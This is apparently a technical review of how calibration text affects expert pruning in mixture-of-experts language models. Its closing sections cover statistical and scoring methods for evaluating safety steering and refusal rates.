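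After EAN removed a quarter of its experts using C4 as the calibration text, the Qwen3 model could no longer solve any of the coding problems. It still scored 71.3% on multiple choice, less than a point below the full model, so the loss would not have shown up in multiple-choice tests alone.

Lasby and colleagues report that many of these models failed to produce coherent output, so the zeros may reflect a broader failure than lost programming skill. The two calibration texts differ in format as well as topic. The researchers put the programming examples into each model's usual chat format, while C4 consists of web documents. Deleting experts that handle chat formatting or long answers could ruin a reply on any subject. Calibrating on ordinary conversations without code would help to distinguish this kind of damage from a loss of programming skill.

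*Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, however, concludes that broad text can match text chosen for the task. It applied Lu and colleagues' reconstruction method to GPT-OSS-20B and compared calibration on C4, which is web text, with calibration on MATH. The C4 version scored 38.9% on MathQA, a set of maths questions, against 40.8% for the MATH version. On MMLU, the general exam benchmark, the C4 version scored 61.7% and the MATH version 58.5%.

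Both of those tests are multiple choice, and multiple-choice scores also held up after calibration on C4 in Lasby and colleagues' experiment. The comparison doesn't cover maths that the model has to work out in writing. Both pruned versions also beat the full model on both tests, so it's doubtful that the scores cleanly measure what pruning removed. The paper reporting this comparison calls the results preliminary.

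### Pruning from a few examples

An operator who knows what a model will be used for can choose the calibration text to match. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, do this with only 25 problems from a domain, together with the model's own answers to them. Their method, EASY-EP, gives each expert the score

$$S_i^{\text{EASY-EP}} = \sum_{h \in X_i} g_i(h)\, \lVert E_i(h) \rVert \left( 1 - \cos(h, \tilde{h}) \right)$$

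where $\tilde{h}$ is the token's vector after the layer has added the routed experts' outputs. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A token with a cosine of 0.80 therefore counts ten times as much as one with a cosine of 0.98. The score is a total, so it favours experts that the chosen domain uses often, which suits a model intended for that domain.

Twenty-five problems seem to be enough to identify the experts to keep. With a simpler score, the sum of gate weights, five coding problems were enough to identify over 90% of the experts that a larger sample would keep, and 25 were enough to identify about 99%. Lists of experts chosen using four sets of maths competition problems shared more than 84% of their experts, whereas two random lists of the same length would share 50%.

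Dong and colleagues deleted half of DeepSeek-R1's routed experts, using a separate mask for each domain. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 66.6%, compared with 67.2% for the full model and 17.4% after random deletion. They then tested some of the pruned models outside their own domain. The last row shows a single mask based on all the target domains:

| Experts chosen on | Maths (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Operating-system tasks | Medicine | Finance |
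|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Maths | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Code | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 75.9 | 57.5 |
| All domains | 75.9 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 91.2 | 58.0 |

Dong and colleagues say the pruned models generalise somewhat, especially between similar domains. The science mask kept most of the model's ability in maths and medicine, which supports this. But the maths mask lowered the science score by 24 points, about twice as much as the science mask lowered the maths score. The code mask did best of the three single-domain masks on operating-system tasks, and it still lost more than half of the full model's score.

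In a narrower test, Dong and colleagues removed only experts that ranked in the top half for just one of three domains (maths, code and science). Removing the maths specialists lowered the AIME score by 9.8 points, while the science score fell by 1.7 and the code score rose by 2.0. Removing the code or science specialists also mainly affected their own domain. This is stronger evidence for domain-specific roles than routing counts, because it measures how removing the experts affects performance.

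The form of the calibration text mattered too, even within a domain. Here are the scores of DeepSeek-R1 with half its experts deleted by EASY-EP, with random deletion for comparison:

| Calibration text | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems and the model's own answers | 79.2 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| Problems alone | 66.0 | 50.9 | 70.8 |
| Pretraining text from the same domain | 29.3 | 38.3 | 66.2 |
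| General web text (CommonCrawl) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 |
| None (random deletion) | 8.3 | 21.0 | 35.0 |

Topic explains part of the gap between calibrating on web text and calibrating on the model's own answers, since pretraining text from the right domain did much better than general web text. But in maths, the model calibrated on maths text still scored 50 points lower than the one calibrated on its own answers. AIME problems require a long written solution, and Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning damages a reasoning model's ability to generate long answers even when its knowledge of the domain survives.

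Calibrating on unsuitable text can be worse than not calibrating at all. Choosing which experts to delete based on web text gave worse results than deleting them at random on all three benchmarks. A random mask removes about half the experts that mathematics needs, but a mask based on web text can remove a larger share because it removes the experts that web text seldom uses.

### Mixing several kinds of text

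Calibrating on all the tasks a model will have to do can give lower accuracy than calibrating on the matching domain alone. Lasby and colleagues found this when they pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of their code, writing and maths data, although REAP lost less accuracy than the other methods did. The mixture had three times as many samples as each separate set, so a shortage of examples from each domain is unlikely to explain the loss. More probably, the three tasks together need more experts than a half-sized model can keep.

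Dong and colleagues' mixed mask divides each expert's score in a domain by the total for that domain, then adds up the results, so that no domain dominates merely because its scores are larger. With this mask, DeepSeek-R1 kept 91% of its average performance over the eight benchmarks. But it lost a lot in finance, where it scored 58.0%, about the same as with masks made only from maths or science problems. With a mask made from finance questions alone, it scored 78.8%. Including a domain in the mixture therefore doesn't guarantee that pruning will keep the experts that domain needs.

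Lasby and colleagues report better results from a broader calibration mixture and lighter pruning. They deleted 30% of the experts in Kimi-Linear-48B after calibrating on code, tool calls, mathematics, conversations and multilingual text. The model's score fell from 81.8% to 80.8% on the MATH-500 problems and from 82.3% to 81.1% on the HumanEval+ coding test. No calibration sample was longer than 16,384 tokens, but they also tested the model on inputs of up to 131,072 tokens. Its score rose from 36.8% to 37.2% on LongBench v2, a test of questions about long documents, and fell from 55.7% to 52.3% on FRAMES, another long-input test. The mask thus carried over fairly well to longer inputs. The reported tests include no dedicated multilingual benchmark, so they don't show whether the multilingual samples helped preserve the model's multilingual ability.

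## What is lost when a pruned model meets text unlike its calibration text?

A pruning mask changes a little with each new sample of calibration text, even from the same source. The kind of text matters only if switching it changes the mask more than resampling does. Ali and colleagues measured both effects on OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight.

### How far the mask moves

They ranked experts with MoNE, a pruning method that multiplies how often an expert runs by how much its output varies. For calibration they used two separate samples of Zyda-2, the general-purpose text collection, and then the training problems of GSM8K, the school maths benchmark. The table gives the percentage of pruned experts that two masks share:

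| Model | Two general samples, 50% pruned | General and maths, 50% pruned | General and maths, 25% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 93.6 | 65.2 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 95.8 | 70.3 | 50.0 |
| Moonlight | 95.8 | 66.1 | 60.8 |
| Expected by chance | 50 | 50 | 25 |

With half the experts pruned, calibrating on a new sample of general text changed 4–6% of the list of pruned experts, while calibrating on maths changed about a third. Two random lists would share 50% of their experts, so an overlap of 65% is only 15 percentage points above chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the general and maths lists score between 0.30 and 0.41, and the two general lists between 0.87 and 0.92. At 25% pruning, the general and maths lists share fewer experts, but so would random lists, and the rescaled scores (0.25 to 0.48) are not consistently higher or lower than at 50%.

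The maths sample was also smaller, at 1.2–1.4 million tokens compared with 4.1 million for the general text. When Ali and colleagues cut the general text to the same length, switching domains still changed the mask 3.9 to 9.3 times as much as resampling did. They drew only one maths sample, so they can't tell how much a maths mask varies between samples. Sampling noise seems modest for other scoring rules too. *RAZOR* (2026) reports that when REAP pruned half the experts using two separate samples, 89.5% of the experts it kept were the same, even at the smallest sample size in the comparison.

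The busiest experts can differ more between encyclopedia text and code. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, recorded routing in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on half a million tokens each of Wikipedia articles and code. The model has 256 routed experts per layer. Only 16.4% of the 64 busiest on Wikipedia were also among the 64 busiest on code, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

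They then calculated how much of the router's weight a mask would preserve. The 128 experts per layer that rank highest on code carry 81.3% of the weight on code. The 128 that rank highest on Wikipedia carry only 38.0% of the weight on code, while a random half would carry about 50%. This may be why Dong and colleagues damaged DeepSeek-R1 more when they used web text to choose which experts to prune than when they deleted experts at random. Keeping both top halves would mean keeping 198 of the 256 experts, which leaves less than a quarter to delete.

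Chen and Yao conclude from routing weights, without testing a pruned model, that models pruned for one domain don't transfer to another. But after pruning, the router sends tokens that would have gone to the removed experts to other experts, some of which may process them well enough.

### What general calibration costs in maths and code

Ali and colleagues tested models pruned with MoNE, which keeps each removed expert's place in the router but replaces the expert with a constant, its average output on the calibration text. With general calibration text and a quarter of the experts replaced, the three models kept 92–97% of their accuracy on nine multiple-choice tasks, but 5–65% of their GSM8K scores and at most 17% of their scores on code.

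Multiple-choice scores understate the damage from pruning, because guessing on these nine tasks would score about 40%. The pruned models kept 79–93% of their accuracy above chance, which is still far more than they kept when they had to write out a solution or a program.

Calibrating on maths removed the loss in maths. The GSM8K scores with a quarter of the experts pruned were:

| Model | Full model | General calibration | Maths calibration |
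|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 45.5 | 2.4 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 37.5 | 24.6 | 37.8 |
| Moonlight | 73.8 | 32.6 | 73.8 |

The contrast is even larger in OLMoE with half its experts pruned. The most useful comparison drops the constants and lets the router send each token to the remaining experts. The model scored 0.68 on GSM8K with the general mask and 44.28 with the maths mask, against 45.49 for the full model. Both pruned models have the same number of experts and use the same rerouting rule, so the 43.6-point difference is due entirely to which experts were kept.

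The maths mask also gave this model a better multiple-choice average, 54.0 compared with 51.5, because gains on MMLU outweighed losses on common-sense questions. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost multiple-choice accuracy when Ali and colleagues calibrated MoNE on maths.

The choice of calibration text also affects quantization. When the researchers kept every expert but stored the weights in three bits, calibrating on GSM8K instead of general text raised GSM8K scores by 8.6 points on one model and 22.7 on another.

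### Separating the mask from its replacements

In a method like MoNE, new calibration text changes both which experts the method removes and the constants that replace them, since each constant is an average over that text. Ali and colleagues separated these two effects on OLMoE at 50% pruning. They used one of two texts to choose which experts to remove and either the same text or the other to compute the replacements, and tested all four combinations.

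They did this for MoNE's constant and for a replacement of their own, the "tilted novice", which adds a small linear adjustment that depends on the token's vector. Rerouting has nothing to compute, so it has one score per mask. These are average accuracies on the nine multiple-choice tasks:

| What fills the gap | Mask chosen on | Replacement computed on general text | Replacement computed on maths |
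|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | General text | 49.09 | 48.12 |
| Constant | Maths | 51.74 | 48.93 |
| Tilted novice | General text | 52.54 | 51.03 |
| Tilted novice | Maths | 53.81 | 50.95 |
| Rerouting | General text | 51.48 | – |
| Rerouting | Maths | 54.00 | – |

Switching MoNE's calibration text from general text to maths changed the score only from 49.09 to 48.93, because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. The maths mask raised the score by about 2.6 points, while the constants computed on maths lowered it by about 2.8. An expert's average output on school maths problems is presumably a poor substitute for its output on other text.

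The maths mask raised the score with all three ways of filling the gap left by pruned experts, although the gain with the tilted novice was too small to distinguish from noise. Computing the replacements from maths text lowered the score every time. The pattern held when the researchers matched the amounts of text, but they tested only one model at one pruning ratio.

This also complicates the earlier comparison of C4 and Zyda-2 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the masks shared 86% of their experts. With MoNE's constants, the C4 version scored 23.0% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and the Zyda-2 version scored 41.0%. Each version had its own constants as well as its own mask, so the 14% of experts that differed may not be the only cause of the gap.

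### Four calibration texts and one model

Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, pruned the same Qwen3.6 model in which Chen and Yao had measured routing. They deleted 30% of its experts with REAP four times, changing only the calibration text, and stored each result in roughly four bits per weight. HumanEval and MBPP both ask for short Python programs, MuSR tests reasoning about stories, and IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions:

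| Calibration text | GSM8K | Math-Hard | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU | MuSR | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 88.3 | 53.9 | 71.3 | 14.8 | 81.1 | 43.1 | 79.7 |
| C4 (web text) | 89.8 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 52.4 | 82.7 | 41.8 | 77.1 |
| Code | 89.1 | 55.7 | 66.5 | 51.6 | 79.6 | 42.7 | 78.2 |
| Maths | 89.6 | 56.0 | 72.0 | 26.4 | 80.4 | 43.8 | 81.5 |

We would expect some of this from Ali and colleagues' results. Calibrating on web text preserved general knowledge, but it led to a score on hard maths problems nearly 50% lower than calibrating on maths text did. It also gave by far the worst score on HumanEval.

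Calibrating on web text gave the best scores on GSM8K, a maths test, and MBPP, a programming test. Calibrating on maths text preserved performance on HumanEval, another programming test, better than calibrating on code did. The default mixture came second on HumanEval and last on MBPP, with 14.8%.

Two tests of short Python programs rank the calibration texts in nearly opposite orders, which would be surprising if pruning had simply removed programming skill. More likely, some of the pruning masks changed how the model formats its answers, and one test's automatic scoring accepts more of these changes than the other's. Reading the failed answers would show whether this is the cause.

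Benazir and colleagues recommend the default mixture as the safest general choice because it avoids the largest failures in any one domain, but the mixture's MBPP score is the lowest in their table and 38 points below the best. By that standard, code was the safest choice, as it never fell more than 5.5 points below the best text on any test. However, each text had only a single run, so this is weak support for calibrating every model on code.

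### When the scoring rule changes too

Two lists of experts can also differ because researchers scored the experts differently. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes pruning Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 512 routed experts per layer, to solve the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles within a fixed amount of memory. The experts selected with REAP on coding text differed substantially from those selected by counting expert use on the puzzles.

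This may be another effect of domain, but the scoring rule changed along with the text. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) shows that changing the rule alone can make a large difference. When the researchers kept half of a model's experts for coding, rules based on frequency and rules based on output size agreed on only 56–64% of the experts to keep. That disagreement is at least as large as the one between general text and maths in Ali and colleagues' masks. The puzzle lists might have differed just as much if both had come from the same text.

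The puzzle solvers combined the two kinds of list. They used REAP to cut each layer to 384 experts, then reached 296 by exchanging little-used experts according to their use on the puzzles and protecting some that the model needs for writing programs. Pruning based only on how often the puzzles used each expert lowered accuracy, so text from the intended task was not enough with that scoring rule.

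When Liu and colleagues compared web text, code and maths, the two scores that depended least on the calibration text were averages that leave out the gate weight $g_i(h)$. One is REAP's score without that weight, which they call mean activation norm, and the other is a version of it that squares the output sizes.

Stability alone doesn't make a score useful, because a fixed random list of experts would also be perfectly stable. Liu and colleagues therefore calibrated four models on C4 and tested them on 16 benchmarks covering code, writing, maths and multiple choice. The two stable scores had the best average ranks and beat the strongest earlier rule by 4.0 points on average and by up to 8.8. This is good evidence that a score less dependent on the calibration text helps when the model's future tasks are unknown.

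For a known task, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping frequency and gate weights in the score, which make it depend on the calibration text. The coding results fit this advice. When half the experts were kept, the selections made with REAP and mean activation norm overlapped by 92%, but when a quarter were kept, REAP scored 6.7 points higher.

### Where the calibration text made little difference

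Salim, Wu and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They normally calibrated GPT-OSS-20B on only 64 text samples. The pruned model scored best with about three-quarters of its experts left, and roughly matched the full model's scores with half left.

The best proportion was similar for maths, science, humanities and social science. Salim and colleagues suggest that much of the redundancy comes from the architecture rather than from particular subjects. They add that their general calibration text may have favoured generalist experts, so more specialised text could reveal larger differences between subjects.

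They also calibrated on a private collection of Traditional Chinese text covering 26 domains. The resulting model averaged 50.8% on MathQA and MMLU, compared with 50.3% for the model calibrated on C4 and 49.7% for the one calibrated on the competition problems in MATH. The three pruned models scored about the same despite their very different calibration texts, but the full model averaged only 46.4%, which again casts doubt on how well these tests measure the damage from pruning.

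Including some of the missing kind of text in calibration can also restore lost performance without much loss elsewhere. In *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Donggeun Kim deleted half the experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B after calibrating on 1,000 conversations about ordinary photographs. The model's score on ChartQA, which tests questions about charts, fell from 85.3 to 69.6. When he replaced 300 of the conversations with reasoning about charts, the pruned model scored 83.5. Its score on MMStar, a general visual benchmark, rose by 4.1 points, and its scores on two others hardly changed.

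Changing the number of samples mattered much less than changing their content. When Kim used fewer photograph conversations, down to 100, the ChartQA score fell by at most 3.5 points. Dong and colleagues found that a mask made from 10 worked examples and one made from 25 shared 93% of their experts.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, got stable results with 32 calibration samples and found no consistent benefit from 64 or 128. But they calibrated on C4 for general tests, on GSM8K training problems for GSM8K and a harder maths test, and on old competition papers for newer ones. So 32 samples may be enough when the text suits the task, but the results provide little evidence about what happens when it doesn't.

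Further training can also make up for a poor choice of experts. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes building a dense model from eight experts per layer, then training it to imitate the original. Changing the calibration domain replaced 22–30% of the selected experts, but replacing about a quarter changed final accuracy by only 1.0–1.6 points. Lu and colleagues closed most of the gap between web and maths calibration by training the pruned Mixtral on maths.

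### Why the results disagree

Most of the conflict comes from what the researchers tested. Salim and colleagues used GSM8K, but compared C4 with the competition problems only on multiple-choice tests. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, the same pruned model could do almost as well as the original on multiple choice but very badly on arithmetic.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a pruned model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of the tokens it writes, and a better choice of experts would reduce this to 0.1%. On an answer of one token, the two models succeed 99% and 99.9% of the time, so a test would barely separate them. On a solution of 150 tokens, the chances of avoiding any such mistake are

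$$0.99^{150} \approx 0.22 \qquad 0.999^{150} \approx 0.86$$

Real mistakes are not independent, and a model can sometimes notice one and recover. But long answers will generally magnify differences between masks that are hard to see in short answers. This also fits the Qwen3.6 results, where the web-text mask worked for school maths but failed on harder problems, which usually need longer solutions.

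Multiple-choice scores can also understate how much knowledge a pruned model retains. With half its experts pruned, one version of Moonlight answered "A" to 93% of MMLU questions. When Ali and colleagues corrected for preferences for particular answer letters, the score of the version with tilted novices rose from 28.7% to 37.7%.

The pruning ratio matters as well, and one of Wang, Tao and colleagues' experiments shows this with little else changing. They calibrated Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K and then tested it on GSM8K and on the MATH500 competition problems. With the second of their two methods, DCEP, which keeps a set of experts whose outputs together resemble the full range, it scored:

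| Experts deleted | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| 25% | 88.9 | 86.6 |
| 50% | 88.9 | 51.6 |

The mask, calibrated on school maths problems from GSM8K, carried over to competition maths at 25% pruning but mostly did not at 50%. An operator who checked only GSM8K would miss this failure and think that deleting half the experts had done no harm.

Light pruning isn't safe for every model, though. Here are GSM8K scores from several experiments that calibrated on general text and deleted 25–30% of the experts:

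| Model | Full model | After pruning | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 45.5 | 2.4 | 5% |
| Moonlight | 73.8 | 32.6 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 37.5 | 24.6 | 65% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.6 | 41.0 | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 87.1 | 89.8 | 103% |

The first three rows use MoNE, the Mixtral row uses Lu and colleagues' search, and the Qwen3.6 row uses REAP. Differences in method could explain some of the spread, but the three models that share a method and a calibration text still kept anywhere from 5% to 65% of their scores. Salim and colleagues studied only GPT-OSS-20B and acknowledge that their findings may not hold for other architectures or sizes.

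The effect of the pruning ratio within Qwen3.6 is harder to determine. Benazir and colleagues report 93.9% on HumanEval for another pruned and quantised version, compared with 71.3% for the default mixture at 30% pruning. They give that version's pruning ratio as 20%, but pruning shrank the model by 25%, which would require removing more than a quarter of its experts. The two scores therefore don't reliably show a steep loss between 20% and 30% pruning. The evaluations may have differed in some other way.

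Broad calibration data helps if it includes the kinds of input the pruned model will face. C4 covers a very wide range of topics but contains few worked solutions, programming exercises or chat replies, which may be why pruning with it preserves multiple-choice knowledge so much better than long answers. Kim's mixture worked because it contained charts, and a collection of photographs might have failed, however large.

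Including the right text in the calibration mixture is not always enough, as Dong and colleagues' finance score and the 14.8% on MBPP show. An operator would do best to calibrate on examples of every kind of answer the model must write, prune lightly, and test each kind separately.

### English calibration and other languages

Salim and colleagues' results across languages are harder to reconcile with the other findings. They calibrated on English text and tested GPT-OSS-20B on a multiple-choice exam in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. At moderate pruning, English calibration stayed competitive in all seven languages. Under heavier pruning, calibrating in a different language from the test did more harm, though calibrating on C4 held up better than calibrating on exam questions.

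This agrees with Bandarkar and colleagues' evidence that languages share much of their routing in the middle layers. The Traditional Chinese collection also supports this, since a model calibrated on it did well on English tests.

Wang, Tao and colleagues' results point the other way, although they were not studying languages. They calibrated Qwen3-30B-A3B on C4, which is English, and tested it on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam:

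| Experts deleted | Chosen by | MMLU (English) | C-Eval (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| 25% | DCEP | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| 25% | REAP | 75.1 | 70.0 |
| 25% | Random choice | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| 50% | DCEP | 60.0 | 44.9 |
| 50% | REAP | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| 50% | Random choice | 51.5 | 46.3 |

At 25% pruning, DCEP lowered the model's score by 4 points on the English exam and 18 on the Chinese exam. DCEP and REAP both beat random deletion on the English exam at either ratio, but did worse than random deletion on the Chinese exam. Calibrating on English web text seems to have led both methods to remove some experts that the model needed for the Chinese exam. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, both methods beat random deletion on C-Eval at 25% pruning.

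Both groups used multiple-choice exams, so the format can't explain this conflict, but the content might. Salim and colleagues' exam has the same questions in every language, while C-Eval includes subjects such as Chinese law and history, which English web text seldom covers. Pruning may have removed Qwen3's experts for those subjects rather than for the Chinese language. Qwen3 also has 128 experts per layer, compared with 32 in GPT-OSS-20B, so it may have had more specialized experts to lose. Both sets of results show that English calibration becomes riskier under heavy pruning, so they conflict only on light pruning.

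## How well do the experiments measure transfer?

Most tests of safety steering use short, direct requests both to choose the experts and to measure the effect of steering them. Switching to another such dataset changes the wording and some of the topics, but each input is usually still a single request in English, with no earlier conversation and no tools. Steering the chosen experts could therefore work in every test of this kind but not in ordinary use.

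### Long conversations, tools and other languages

No published study seems to have tested expert steering in long conversations or in tool use. Research on other kinds of steering suggests that conversation length matters. *DIAL* (2026) steers every token without using experts. In a ten-turn conversation, its score for the intended concept fell from 1.13 on the second turn to 0.69 on the tenth. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) gives an example of a model that answered a request safely when it came all at once, but drifted into an unsafe answer when it came in four parts.

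Tests of pruning include tool use. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, calibrated three models on either coding prompts or records of agents fixing software, then tested them on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Going from coding prompts to this benchmark is a real change of context, but the agent records are much closer to the test.

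Researchers have tested steering in other languages on maths and medical questions and to reduce refusals, but nobody seems to have tested whether safety experts chosen in English strengthen refusals in another language. The nearest evidence comes from *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most with harmful requests. In layer 11, the English list shared five to seven experts with each Indian language's list, but in the last layer it shared at most two. A list from the middle layers therefore has a better chance of transferring than one from the last layer, though they didn't test this by intervening on the experts.

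Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did intervene across languages in *What MoE Routing Controls*, but on topics rather than refusals. They identified the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B's middle layers used most for Chinese religious words, then promoted those experts on English prompts. English religious words became 7.1 times as likely as when the researchers promoted random experts. But their probability was still under 1%, and the model's text hardly changed. A test that measured only probabilities would have counted this as successful transfer.

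### How much could be chance?

If a model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ independent test prompts, the 95% interval around that share is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a refusal rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way for 100 prompts and 4 points for 500. Fayyaz and colleagues' four sets of harmful requests have between 60 and 500 prompts. On the smallest set, Mixtral's improvement from 12% to 17% amounts to three more safe responses. Prompts written from a single template, like the 756 questions that Dahlke and colleagues used, also provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts.

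Comparing answers to the same prompts before and after steering is usually more precise, because prompts with unchanged results cancel out. If $b$ results change in one direction and $c$ in the other, the interval for the overall change is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) chose five experts using ten benign and ten harmful prompts, then switched them off for 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14, because 18 refusals became answers and 8 answers became refusals. A normal approximation for paired results gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 19.8 percentage points for this fall. An exact test gives about an 8% probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 if switching off the experts had no systematic effect.

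In a separate run with five experts chosen by another method, refusals fell from 34 to 22. The unsteered model had refused 24 prompts in the other run. If both runs used the same prompts, random variation in the answers or inconsistent labelling changed the count by as much as the first intervention did.

Choosing the best of many candidates on a small set exaggerates the effect further. Suppose 50 candidate interventions all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tries each on 25 prompts. Each result has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best candidate will score about 72% on average. On new prompts it will fall back to about 50%, which could look like a failure to transfer.

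Real candidates are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are partly correlated and the exaggeration is smaller. Measuring the winner on new prompts removes the exaggeration from the reported effect. Marbut and colleagues did this, choosing on 25 prompts and testing on 100 others. A researcher who makes many comparisons also has to allow for false positives. Ali and colleagues corrected for all 111 comparisons behind their conclusions about pruning. Without that correction, about five or six would have looked significant at the usual 5% level even if none of the differences had been real.

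Results near a ceiling, like most of SteerMoE's safety scores, are weak evidence about transfer, partly because the same steering effect changes a percentage less when it starts near 0% or 100%. On the log-odds scale, $\log(p/(1-p))$, an increase of one unit raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but raises 98% only to 99.3%. Comparing gains of 23 points and 1.3 points would suggest that steering had failed to transfer, even though the increase in log-odds was identical. Test sets should therefore include prompts that the unsteered model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

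### Comparing with the right experts and prompts

Changing enough experts can disturb a model whichever ones are chosen, so the basic control is to change the same number of random experts. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did this in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. Before switching any experts off, they fixed six lists of 16 experts, each linked by routing to one kind of text: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, maths, code or general knowledge. A list passed only if switching it off hurt the model's performance on its own kind of text clearly more than switching off random lists did, and at least three times as much as it hurt performance on related kinds.

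Only the Arabic list passed the stricter rule, which allowed for sampling error. The Spanish list looked selective on one set of passages, but on Wikipedia articles it damaged Arabic too much to pass. Switching off the maths list lowered accuracy on a general exam as well as on maths problems, though its effect looked more specific when measured by the probability the model assigned to correct solutions. However, each list seems to contain the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. This groups unrelated experts, which could make real specialists harder to detect.

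Using an equal number of random experts is still too easy a comparison if the chosen experts run far more often than the random ones. Athmaram and colleagues therefore also matched random experts to the religion experts, once on how often they ran and once on the size of their outputs. The table shows how many times as likely religious words were with the chosen experts as with each control. The second column uses a separate list of words:

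| Control experts | Main word list | Separate word list |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| Random, equally used | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Random, equal output size | 6.6 | 1.5 |

The chosen experts beat every control, so it matters which experts are chosen, but their advantage on the separate list shrinks from 12.4 times to 1.5 times with a stricter control. An ideal control would match the chosen experts on both use and output size. It could also match gate weight, as *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) does.

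As another useful control, *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) switches off the experts found for one question while asking a different one. If the model fails just as often, the experts are probably important for answering questions in general.

Safety tests also need harmless prompts, preferably ones that closely resemble the harmful ones. Suppose steering raises refusals of harmful requests from 70% to 90%, and refusals of harmless ones from 5% to 20%. Signal detection theory measures how well the model separates the two groups with

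$$d' = z(\text{harmful refused}) - z(\text{harmless refused})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage to its position on a normal curve. Here $d'$ is 2.17 before steering and 2.12 afterwards. The model refuses more of everything and is no better at telling the requests apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this analysis to system prompts and concludes, as its title says, that they mainly change the overall tendency to refuse. The same analysis would suit safety experts.

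Experiments should test general ability separately and include tasks that require written solutions or programs, because pruned models can keep their multiple-choice scores while losing the ability to write long answers.

### How to score a refusal

The simplest way to score a reply is to search it for phrases such as "I cannot". Researchers also use safety classifiers, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and model judges, which are general language models given grading instructions.

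Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 1,040 replies to eight scorers. The replies came from two dense models answering harmful requests, and the first author had labelled 48 of them as harmful. These are the results for phrase matching and three classifiers:

| Scorer | Harmful replies missed | Other replies wrongly counted | Total counted as harmful |
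|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 |

OpenAI Moderation's total is the closest to 48, but it found only 13 of the 48 harmful replies. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable than Llama-3, OpenAI Moderation rated Llama-2 as less vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference. A model judge with written criteria came closest to the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This result depends partly on one author's view of harm, since another person might have labelled some replies differently.

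Phrase matching is especially risky for steered models because it counts a garbled reply with no refusal phrase as an answer. It also handles indirect refusals and partial help badly, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses two judges from different model families. A scorer for steering experiments should have a separate category for replies that neither refuse nor answer.

Estimates of how often automated graders agree vary widely. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three model judges on fifteen benchmarks, and all three gave the same label only about 22% of the time. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three other classifiers agreed with the main scorer on 85–91% of labels for compliance with harmful requests and 94–95% of labels for refusals of harmless ones. The fifteen benchmarks mixed different grading tasks, and two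 of the three judges were small models, so the 22% figure probably understates agreement on a simple question such as whether a reply is a refusal.

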